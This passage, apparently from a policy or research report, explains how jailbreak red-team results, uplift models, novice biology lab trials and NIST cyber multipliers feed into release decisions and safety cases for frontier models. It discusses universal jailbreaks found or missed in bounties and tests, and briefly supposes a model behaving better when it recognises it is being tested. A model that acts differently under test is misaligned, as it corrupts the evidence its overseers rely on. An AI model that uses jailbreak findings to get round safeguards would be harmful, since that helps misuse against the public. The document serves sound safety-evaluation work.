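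OpenAI may have patched the institute's jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The methods also differed, since the institute's experts had inside information and could adjust each attack, while FAR.AI sent fixed attack combinations through the public interface. FAR.AI's test is better for comparing companies because every model faced the same attacks, but the institute's results are stronger evidence of what a determined expert could do than a zero on the leaderboard is.

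### What zero successes prove

Suppose each hour of testing has the same small chance, *p*, of producing a universal jailbreak, and that the hours are independent. The chance of finding none in *n* hours is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible value of *p* to be the one that gives only a 5% chance of such a clean result. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This upper bound, known as the rule of three, has 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

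If red-teamers work for 3,000 hours without a success, the upper bound on their success rate is 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 100,000 hours attacking the model, that result is compatible with as many as 100 successes.

| Hours of testing with no success | Highest plausible rate | Finds in 100,000 public hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per 100 hours | 1,000 |
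| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 |

The testing in the last row would take about 150 people working full-time for a year. Even after that testing, the chance of at least one find in 100,000 public hours would be 63% at the highest plausible rate.

Anthropic's two tests show that finding no universal jailbreak can be weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. The bounty produced none in 3,000 hours, and the demo produced one in about 3,700. If the demo's rate were also the true rate in the bounty, a 3,000-hour test would still have had about a 44% chance of finding none. The two systems weren't identical, but their results are statistically almost the same.

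The rule fits FAR.AI's random search better than it fits human testing, because the researchers drew combinations at random. Zero successes in 1,000 draws means that up to 0.3% of combinations might work. With more than 100 million combinations, that could still leave around 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used the same rule to estimate that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it this way would cost at least $14,200. The same estimate applies to Grok and Gemini in biology. This figure mainly reflects how much FAR.AI tested, so it can't show which of these models is harder to jailbreak.

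For human attackers, even this cautious bound can be too optimistic, because its assumptions are wrong in several ways.

- People learn. In the demo, all four complete successes came in the last two of seven days. If effort had been even across the week and the chance of success constant, the probability of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Effort probably wasn't even, since Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, but participants were also building on what they had already tried.
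- People share. The bound concerns how often someone finds a jailbreak, but one find that reaches a public forum may serve thousands of users who could never have found it themselves.
- People choose where to look. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert put together. A bound from random search says almost nothing about the expert's success rate.
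- Testers repeat each other's work. If 100 people all spend their first ten hours on the same famous jailbreaks, those 1,000 hours may be worth little more than ten.

When a few people are much better at breaking safeguards than everyone else, counting people makes more sense than counting hours. None of the bounty's 183 active participants succeeded, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is about 1.64%, or up to 164 out of 10,000.

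A red-team test can also overstate risk, because most of the public is less skilled than a selected red team, and a real attacker may lose accounts or face a patched system. For a particular service, these effects may well outweigh the errors that understate risk, but a developer that relies on them needs separate evidence, which the rule of three can't provide.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test in which no attack succeeds may still contain information about how close the safeguards came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe if testers send it only once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures that a limited test would miss.

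In one method, testers first estimate the probability that each test request will produce the harmful output. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without sending the request a million times. They then take the ten highest probabilities and look at how the worst case grows with the number of requests.

The forecast relies on the worst request's chance of success rising in a regular way as the number of requests grows. With each tenfold increase, the logarithm of that chance shrinks toward zero by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of about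 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 60. The forecast is therefore that the model would probably fail in wide use, even if it refused all 1,000 test requests.

Jones and colleagues tested whether small samples of requests can predict the worst case in much larger ones. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

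Forecasts that are too low are the most worrying for safety. The method underestimated the true probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler model that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of focusing on the worst ones. A developer could allow for this by treating the forecast as a middle estimate and planning for a considerably higher probability.

This method learns more from a failed attack than recording a zero would, and it suits a model that will receive billions of requests. However, it assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. It can predict that one of the next 100,000 similar attempts will probably work, but not what will happen when someone studies the first hundred refusals and invents a different kind of attack.

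## Turning evasion effort into an estimate of harm

Red-teamers can measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how much harm that delay would prevent. This is sometimes obvious, because safeguards hardly matter if an attacker can get past them in a minute, and the AI saves an attacker no time if getting past them takes longer than the AI would save. For the cases in between, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, a calculation that converts evasion time into expected harm per year. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper, describes this as one of several ways to get from test results to a decision.

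### The uplift model

The calculation covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer needs six inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars
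- *T*, the time people put into an attempt, which varies from person to person
- *p(t)*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person puts in time *t*
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per week if the AI assistant answered all of them
- *E(r)*, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, which comes from the red team

The success curve *p(t)* has three versions: one for a world without the assistant (p_none), one for the pre-mitigation assistant (p_pre) and one for the safeguarded assistant (p_post). The same formula gives the yearly harm in each case:

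> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *f(t)* is the distribution of *T* across people, so the integral is the chance of success averaged over everyone who tries, from those who quit after three weeks to those who persist for a year. The uplift from releasing the safeguarded assistant is R_post − R_none.

Experts can estimate the first two curves. The developer derives the third from the second, using what the paper numbers as equation 4:

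> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The right-hand side is the chance of success for someone who has had *r* requests answered by the unprotected assistant, which takes *r/Q* weeks. With safeguards, the same person reaches the same chance of success later, because they also spend *E(r)* on evasion. Safeguards therefore shift each point on the success curve to the right without changing its height.

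Suppose a novice would make ten requests a week to an unprotected assistant, so a project needing 20 requests would take two weeks. If evading the safeguards takes eight hours per request, or 0.2 of a 40-hour week, the same project would take 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6 weeks, three times as long.

Equation 2 in the paper, which gives harm without the assistant, misprints p_none as p_pre. As printed, the equation makes this harm equal to the harm from an assistant with no safeguards. Releasing the assistant with any safeguard that slowed people down would then appear to reduce harm.

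### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Novices make ten attempts a year, and a success kills 1,000 people on average. Of those who try, 40% spend 3 weeks, 30% spend 8, 20% spend 16 and 10% spend 40, so the mean is 10.8 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.4 points with the unprotected assistant. Because the chance of success rises linearly with time, the average chance is the weekly increase times the mean time.

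| Situation | Calculation | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 × 1,000 × 0.0005 × 10.8 | 54 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 × 1,000 × 0.004 × 10.8 | 432 | 378 |
| Safeguards that triple the time needed | 10 × 1,000 × 0.004 × 10.8 ÷ 3 | 144 | 90 |

These are long-run averages. An expected 54 deaths a year means one successful attack roughly every 18 or 19 years, with no deaths in most years. An expected 432 deaths a year means one about every 2.3 years.

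If the developer accepts an uplift of at most 50, total harm can't exceed 104, so the safeguards must slow attackers by a factor of 432 ÷ 104, or about 4.2. At ten requests a week, the evasion time must rise from eight hours per request to nearly 13. The developer can calculate this before the red team starts and use it as the test's pass mark.

The same calculation can include measures outside the AI company. Clymer and colleagues note that making society more resilient reduces the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that an attack succeeds, without changing evasion time. If better medical preparations halved the deaths per attack, the uplift in the example would fall from 90 to 45, below the limit, with the same safeguards.

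The result depends heavily on whether attackers have to evade the safeguards once or with every request. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak only has to do it once. In the example, a one-off delay would have to last 12 weeks to cut yearly harm from 432 to 144. The AI Security Institute's expert needed roughly seven hours against the stronger of two systems, and a delay of that length would only cut yearly harm to about 425. A novice working alone would probably take longer.

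Variation between attackers also affects the estimate, so *E(r)* is better treated as a distribution than as a single number. Suppose half of the attackers find a published jailbreak and lose no time, while the safeguards slow the other half fivefold. The average slowdown is still threefold, but yearly harm is 259 instead of 144 because the half with the jailbreak do so much of the damage. Developers should calculate the harm from each tester's results and then average the harms, because averaging the times first would hide the most dangerous attackers.

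Real success curves are also unlikely to be straight. If the chance of success grew with the square of the time invested, tripling the time needed would cut harm to a ninth. If the chance rose mostly in the first few weeks and then levelled off, the same delay would reduce harm much less.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Each assumption can fail in the following ways.

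| Assumption | The risk estimate is too low if | The risk estimate is too high if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Success takes at least two weeks of work | a few requests and a few days are enough | even successful attempts take far longer than two weeks and the curve credits short ones |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | the assistant attracts more people, or many start just after a jailbreak appears | identity checks put people off trying |
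| 3. Attempts are independent | attackers learn from one another | one attack leads to controls that stop the next |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | it also helps people choose more damaging plans | it also helps defenders |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly | they switch to easier requests or get blocked answers elsewhere | refusals make them give up early |
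| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | they need fewer requests than assumed, or benefit from a burst of answers | they need more requests than assumed |

The first assumption limits which harms the method can cover. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. If an attacker needs only three answers and spends eight hours evading the safeguards for each, the safeguards add only three working days, and the attacker may finish before the developer notices the jailbreak. They leave such fast-moving harms as an open problem.

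An error in the estimated number of attempts can easily change the decision. If the assistant's release raised attempts from 10 to 15 a year, harm with the safeguards would be 216 and the uplift 162, more than three times the limit. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, described below, gives some reason to worry about such an increase, because a larger share of novices started tasks with AI than without it.

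When safeguards are very strong, the fifth assumption implies that releasing the assistant prevents attacks. In the example, this happens when a slowdown of more than eightfold pushes harm below 54. A real attacker would instead stop using such a slow tool and carry on without it. The developer should therefore treat any negative uplift as zero unless it has separate evidence that the assistant prevents harm.

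For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests at an upper bound to keep the estimate cautious. That works when testing how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks, because testers can collect more answers before each update. In equation 4, a higher number can make the estimate less cautious. If evasion takes eight hours per request, doubling *Q* from 10 to 20 a week makes the safeguards appear to slow attackers fivefold instead of threefold. Estimated harm falls to about 86 and the uplift to 32, so the assistant passes although the safeguards have not improved. A developer should therefore run the calculation with both a low and a high number of requests.

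### Where the inputs come from

The red team supplies only *E(r)*. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities inform p_pre and *Q*. Threat specialists estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist, and the chance of success without the assistant.

For the rarest harms, these specialists have few past cases to go on. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several stated capabilities. Multiplying each risk by 100,000 deaths gives 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year. Such a survey estimates total harm directly, so a developer can use it to check whether the separate inputs multiply to something plausible, but not to find which input is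 wrong. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines expert estimates with historical cases and reference classes (groups of comparable past events), which ties at least some of the guesses to a record.

The chance of success without the assistant also depends on what else people can use. Suppose an open-weight model already gave novices a 0.3% weekly chance of success. Harm without the new assistant would be 324, and safeguards that slowed attackers by a third would bring the uplift to zero. This estimate of marginal risk is correct, but it makes weak safeguards look sufficient. It also doesn't address the problem Wallace and colleagues raised, that total risk can climb while every release passes a marginal test.

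Capability tests cost less than trials with people but are much less direct. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. This result doesn't justify setting p_pre at 4.16 times p_none, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a successful attack requires much more than laboratory work.

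### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using a harmless virus, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The study therefore roughly compares p_none with p_pre.

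The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

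After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that ratio applied to whole attempts in the worked example, an assistant without any safeguards would have an uplift of about 23, well under the limit of 50. At the top of the interval, the uplift would be about 87, so the trial doesn't establish whether the assistant needs safeguards.

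Experts and forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. METR (2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation by one of the people who ran the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That was a reasonable response to evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial can't settle how much risk later models pose.

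One reason is that few people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It also covered 156 hours per person, whereas some attackers in the uplift model persist for many months. Ideally, a developer would use such a trial to draw the whole success curve. Hong and colleagues recorded when people finished each task, but nine completions of the core sequence are too few to show how the chance of success grows with time.

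The AI models also gave bad advice that newer ones might not. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They looked at how participants chose fragments in the DNA task, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested both correct and incorrect fragments and then used the incorrect ones. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

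This raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The 41% is an upper estimate, because some of those who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on work anyway, but it still weakens the argument that practical skill alone held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well. Both findings suggest that repeating the trial could show more uplift, though only a repeat would show how much.

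Participants may have got less out of the models than more practised users would. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might help a model diagnose it. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The study left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates are probably far higher than those of real attempts.

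New trials are slow to arrange. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. Developers would then be relying on somewhat old evidence, which is tolerable only if they can tighten their safeguards later, and developers of open-weight models can't do that after release.

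Even a precise trial result would have to be converted into a risk of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently regarded laboratory skill as one barrier among several. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, predicted the actual trial's result better than biosecurity or virology experts did, so a developer that surveys only subject experts may be getting less accurate estimates than it could.

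### Invented precision and false alarms

An estimate of "90 deaths a year" built on guesses can look more exact than it is. If the number of attempts, the damage, the mean time and the weekly chances of success could each be half or double the values in the worked example, the uplift could be anything from about 6 to 1,440 deaths a year. The same evidence could then support releasing the assistant or withholding it.

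Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say developers should treat its results cautiously when a safety case is sensitive to its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model, since a developer must decide anyway. This argument is convincing for comparing safeguards. In the example, safeguards that triple the time needed cut total harm by two-thirds whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The argument is much less convincing when the developer has to show that harm is below a fixed limit, because the estimate of total harm depends on every uncertain input.

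Caution in each input doesn't solve the problem. Doubling all four inputs to be safe would multiply the estimate by 16. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this conservative would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily, and they leave better methods to future work. They suggest some ways to make the red-team test less pessimistic. For example, their testers may answer the easiest requests on the list first, but a real attacker needs answers in the order that the project requires. A developer that knows this order can make the testers follow it, though this takes more work on the threat profile.

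Another response is to report a range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each parameter separately for several levels of AI capability, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. They then discuss their first estimates under a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. A range would represent the uncertainty better than a single number, but it can't correct an error most experts share. The forecasts for the laboratory trial were too high for both groups, especially the group with AI.

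### NIST's multiplier for cyber harm

Cybercrime is common enough that developers don't have to build an estimate from individual attempts. NIST suggests starting with the harm that a category of attack already causes each year (the baseline) and multiplying it by how much a model would increase that harm.

In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's operating time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the misuse risk from that capability is the added harm, which is 25% of the baseline. For a type of attack that costs $4 billion a year, the added harm would be $1 billion a year.

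The example leaves out the time attackers would spend evading safeguards. If they spent half the time they saved on getting past refusals and replacing banned accounts, each attack would take 90% as long as before. The multiplier would fall to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and the extra harm would fall from $1 billion to about $440 million.

Besides automation and a higher success rate per attack, NIST's method allows for more people attempting attacks. If the same AI model also drew in 10% more attackers, the multiplier without safeguards would be 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375. The uplift model would miss that increase, which could be large for crimes that become cheap and easy, because Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts.

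The baseline can be no more accurate than the crime data used to estimate it. NIST advises counting indirect losses and the cost of defences as well as direct losses, and it acknowledges that harm to privacy or national security is hard to express in dollars. It also warns that the effects are unlikely to be linear. Each extra attack may do less damage if attackers have already hit the easiest targets, or total harm may grow faster than expected if lower costs attract new criminals.

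For rare but very damaging cyberattacks, NIST instead suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. The uplift model calculates the same product, but NIST's version doesn't break the likelihood down into attempts, persistence and success curves. It is quicker to use and easier to explain, but a developer can't directly enter a red team's evasion times into it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a more detailed version of the baseline method. The researchers built a baseline for each attack scenario from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, then estimated how AI would change each factor. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals. The researchers combined these using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and calculates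 the total, producing a spread of possible harms. To cover more scenarios, they experimented with language models as estimators and had one expert check the results for implausible values. This makes the method much easier to repeat when a new model comes out, but a single reviewer checking this way would probably miss many errors that look plausible.

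## How test results decide release, repair and withdrawal

A harm estimate can guide decisions about release, repair or withdrawal only once someone has set a limit to compare it with. NIST leaves the limit to each organisation, and GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or how they should strengthen as models improve. Companies, regulators and one testing group have therefore set their own standards.

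### A number, a comparison or a level

The uplift model suits a numerical limit, which Clymer and colleagues call *T* and define as expected large-scale harm, for example in deaths or dollars per year. Company policies usually have levels such as "high" risk instead, so the paper proposes translating each level into a number first. Safeguards then have to bring a dangerous model's risk down to that of a weaker model at a lower level. Suppose a company would release a "moderate" model without special protection and estimates that it would add 50 expected deaths a year. Safeguards on a "high" model would then have to limit its added harm to 50 expected deaths a year.

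If a company sets a numerical limit on risk, the red team knows before testing what counts as a pass, and outsiders can dispute the limit. But somebody has to sign a document stating how many expected deaths the company will tolerate, and none of the three company frameworks discussed below gives such a figure for misuse.

A developer can instead limit the risk its model adds to what people can already do. This is the only risk that NIST's guideline covers. The limit is easy to apply when an equally capable model is already available, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. But the result depends on which existing models the developer counts, and small increases in risk can add up.

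Most companies define levels of dangerous capability in words and require certain protections once a model reaches each level. People can agree on these descriptions even if they disagree about the chance of a pandemic, but a tester can't determine from a phrase like "meaningful help to novices" which score is too high.

### Who sets each bar

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies. The policies of three leading developers differ from the European Union's Code of Practice and from FAR.AI's July 2026 standard.

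| Bar | Who sets it | What release requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Protections that match the capability thresholds the model has reached | Capability tests, red-teaming and periodic risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, with advice from an internal group | Sufficient safeguards for any model with "High" capability | Tests of capabilities and of safeguards |
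| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | An adequate safety case for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level | The safety case |
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Acceptable risk after allowing for a safety margin | The developer's risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | FAR.AI | Resistance to known jailbreaks and easily found combinations of them | FAR.AI's own attacks |

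Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to CB-2 among the policy changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold as it learns more, but anyone comparing its decisions on two models should check that it used the same definition for both.

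According to a summary by Future AGI, which sells AI evaluation tools, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed.

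At Google DeepMind, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, but the company chooses both the people who write the safety case and the people who decide whether it is adequate.

The EU Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The Act calls large-scale risks from the most capable models "systemic risks". For each one, a signatory normally defines tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong or its safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before going further, for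 example by restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Under the Code, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. However, setting a measurable risk tier that the current model has not reached commits the developer to stating in advance what results would change its decision. Company policies often fail to do this.

### FAR.AI's minimum

Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard without settling how much risk is acceptable. They argue that a full safety case needs deep risk modelling, whereas a minimum is simple to set: a leading model should have the defences its competitors already use against attacks that anyone can find. Under the standard, no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably make the model give practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks.

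Failing the standard is strong evidence of a weak safeguard, because other companies have shown that the attack is preventable. A failure also points to repairs. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of one at a time.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and under FAR.AI's 75% cut-off, a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests would not count as universal, although someone using it to ask 20 questions could expect answers to 14. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Gleave reports that someone has used one to get help with cyberattacks from the model.

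The standard also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, beyond its being a leading one. If next year's models help attackers twice as much and the industry's defences stay the same, the standard won't change until FAR.AI revises it. That makes it suitable for public procurement, one of the uses that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes, but a poor substitute for a company's own limit.

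### The claims in a safety case

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could argue from test results to a release. Their safety case is a tree. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above *T*. Three claims support it:

- C1: the only way the assistant adds to this risk is by helping novices along one pathway to harm.
- C2: as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, that help keeps the risk below *T*.
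- C3: the safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the testing falls under C2, which has its own branches. The evidence in the following table comes from the tests described in earlier sections, or from company records where no test applies.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| C1: no other route to this harm | Threat modelling and tests of dangerous capabilities, including with experts |
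| C2.1: the developer corrects rising risk within a month | Response drills and the record of past repairs |
| C2.2.1: the main red-team test understates the safeguards | A representative set of requests, skilled and motivated testers, and safeguards no stronger than the ones in use |
| C2.2.2: separate tests of bans and patching are also cautious | Times from the team that replaces banned accounts, and results from patching trials |
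| C2.2.3: the uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert estimates and laboratory trials with novices |
| C2.2.4: nor does it understate the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail | The same model, using the assistant without safeguards |
| C2.3: the resulting estimate, a month ahead, is below *T* | The calculation itself |
| C3: safeguards stay in place | Checks on the live system and regular retests |

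Red-teaming directly supports C2.2.1 and C2.2.2 and contributes to C2.3, but it can't establish the others. A developer could red-team a system well and still have no case for release because the developer never checked whether the live system has the same settings as the one tested.

C2.2.1 also includes the assumption that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A model that could recognise a test might refuse more often during it, which would make the safeguards look better than they are.

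The argument works only if every claim is true. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the seven claims other than C2.3, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 70% sure that all seven are true (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If one is false, the risk may still be below the limit, but the safety case no longer shows that it is.

C1 is probably the hardest claim to defend for the newest models. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote in their system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. A safety case that covers only novices would fail for such a model. The developer would need to add a branch for skilled groups, with equally skilled testers and an uplift model that doesn't assume a budget under $30,000.

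Readers also need results with and without safeguards to follow the argument, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* urges companies to report both. If a company reports only the protected model's low score, C2.2.4 is unsupported because readers can't tell how bad a sudden safeguard failure would be.

### How large the margin of safety should be

NIST gives no formula for the size of its margin of safety, the buffer between the estimated risk and the limit.

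Allowing a margin for error requires stronger safeguards. In the worked example from the uplift model, safeguards had to slow attackers about 4.2-fold to keep the uplift to the limit of 50 expected deaths a year. If the developer thinks its estimate of uplift could be too low by a factor of two, it should aim for 25 instead. Total expected deaths, including the 54 expected without the assistant, must then be no more than 79 a year, so safeguards have to slow attackers about 5.5-fold. At ten requests a week, this raises the required evasion time per request from nearly 13 hours to about 18.

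A developer should decide on this margin before testing begins, just as it should with the threshold for a successful attack.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" differently, for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. Widening it probably lowers the risk, but doesn't by itself ensure a buffer between the estimated risk and the limit, because a company with very cautious classifiers could still be close to its limit if its model were dangerous enough.

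### Testing and correction after release

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, it evaluates the assistant and does not deploy it if the estimated risk is above *T*.
2. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. It follows social media, black markets and new research, as attackers would.
3. Before the estimated risk passes *T*, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

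The third policy only works if the developer can act faster than the risk grows. The paper allows one month to correct a problem, which it calls an arbitrary stand-in for whatever a real developer could conservatively promise. In its simulation, a universal jailbreak appears after release, and the risk passes the limit three months later. A developer that notices the jailbreak promptly and fixes it within one month therefore has two months to spare.

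A delay like this is plausible when an attempt takes months, because a person who gets the jailbreak today still has most of the work ahead. The delay would be much shorter for a harm that takes a few days and a handful of answers. The month for repair also starts only when the developer notices that risk is rising. If an attacker kept the jailbreak private for ten weeks and the repair then took a month, the repair would come about a week too late.

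A repair also cannot delete answers that people have already saved. Someone who used the jailbreak to collect everything needed for a long project could continue after the fix. The forecast should therefore include attempts that began during the gap, even if they succeed much later.

How long safeguards can be down also depends on the margin. The worked example assumes that an attempt has some chance of success even in its first week, so expected harm rises as soon as the safeguards fail. If the limit of 104 deaths applies to the expected total over a year, the safeguards could be completely ineffective for the following periods before the total exceeded the limit.

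| How much the safeguards slow attackers | Expected deaths per year while they work | Time they could be down in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 96 | 9 days |
| 5.5-fold | 79 | 26 days |
| 6-fold | 72 | 32 days |

A developer that promises to correct problems within a month would need safeguards that slow attackers about sixfold, even though a 4.2-fold slowdown is enough to pass the test on release day. A surge of new attempts after the jailbreak became public would shorten all three periods.

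The developer of a hosted model can always respond within hours by switching it off. It might not do so while paying customers depend on the model, so C2.1 needs evidence of the developer's willingness as well as its engineering capability. A developer that has released a model's weights can't promise to switch the model off.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an early example of a company applying a stronger safeguard standard before it had proof that the model required it. The standard, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had warned earlier that its next model might well require these protections.

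In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place. If safeguards were required only when tests showed a need for them, a company that ran few tests would seldom have to add any. But deciding to activate safeguards doesn't show that they are sufficient. Anthropic's evidence on that question came from its bounty and its public demo, and participants in the demo had found a universal jailbreak.

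### Finding, fixing and testing again

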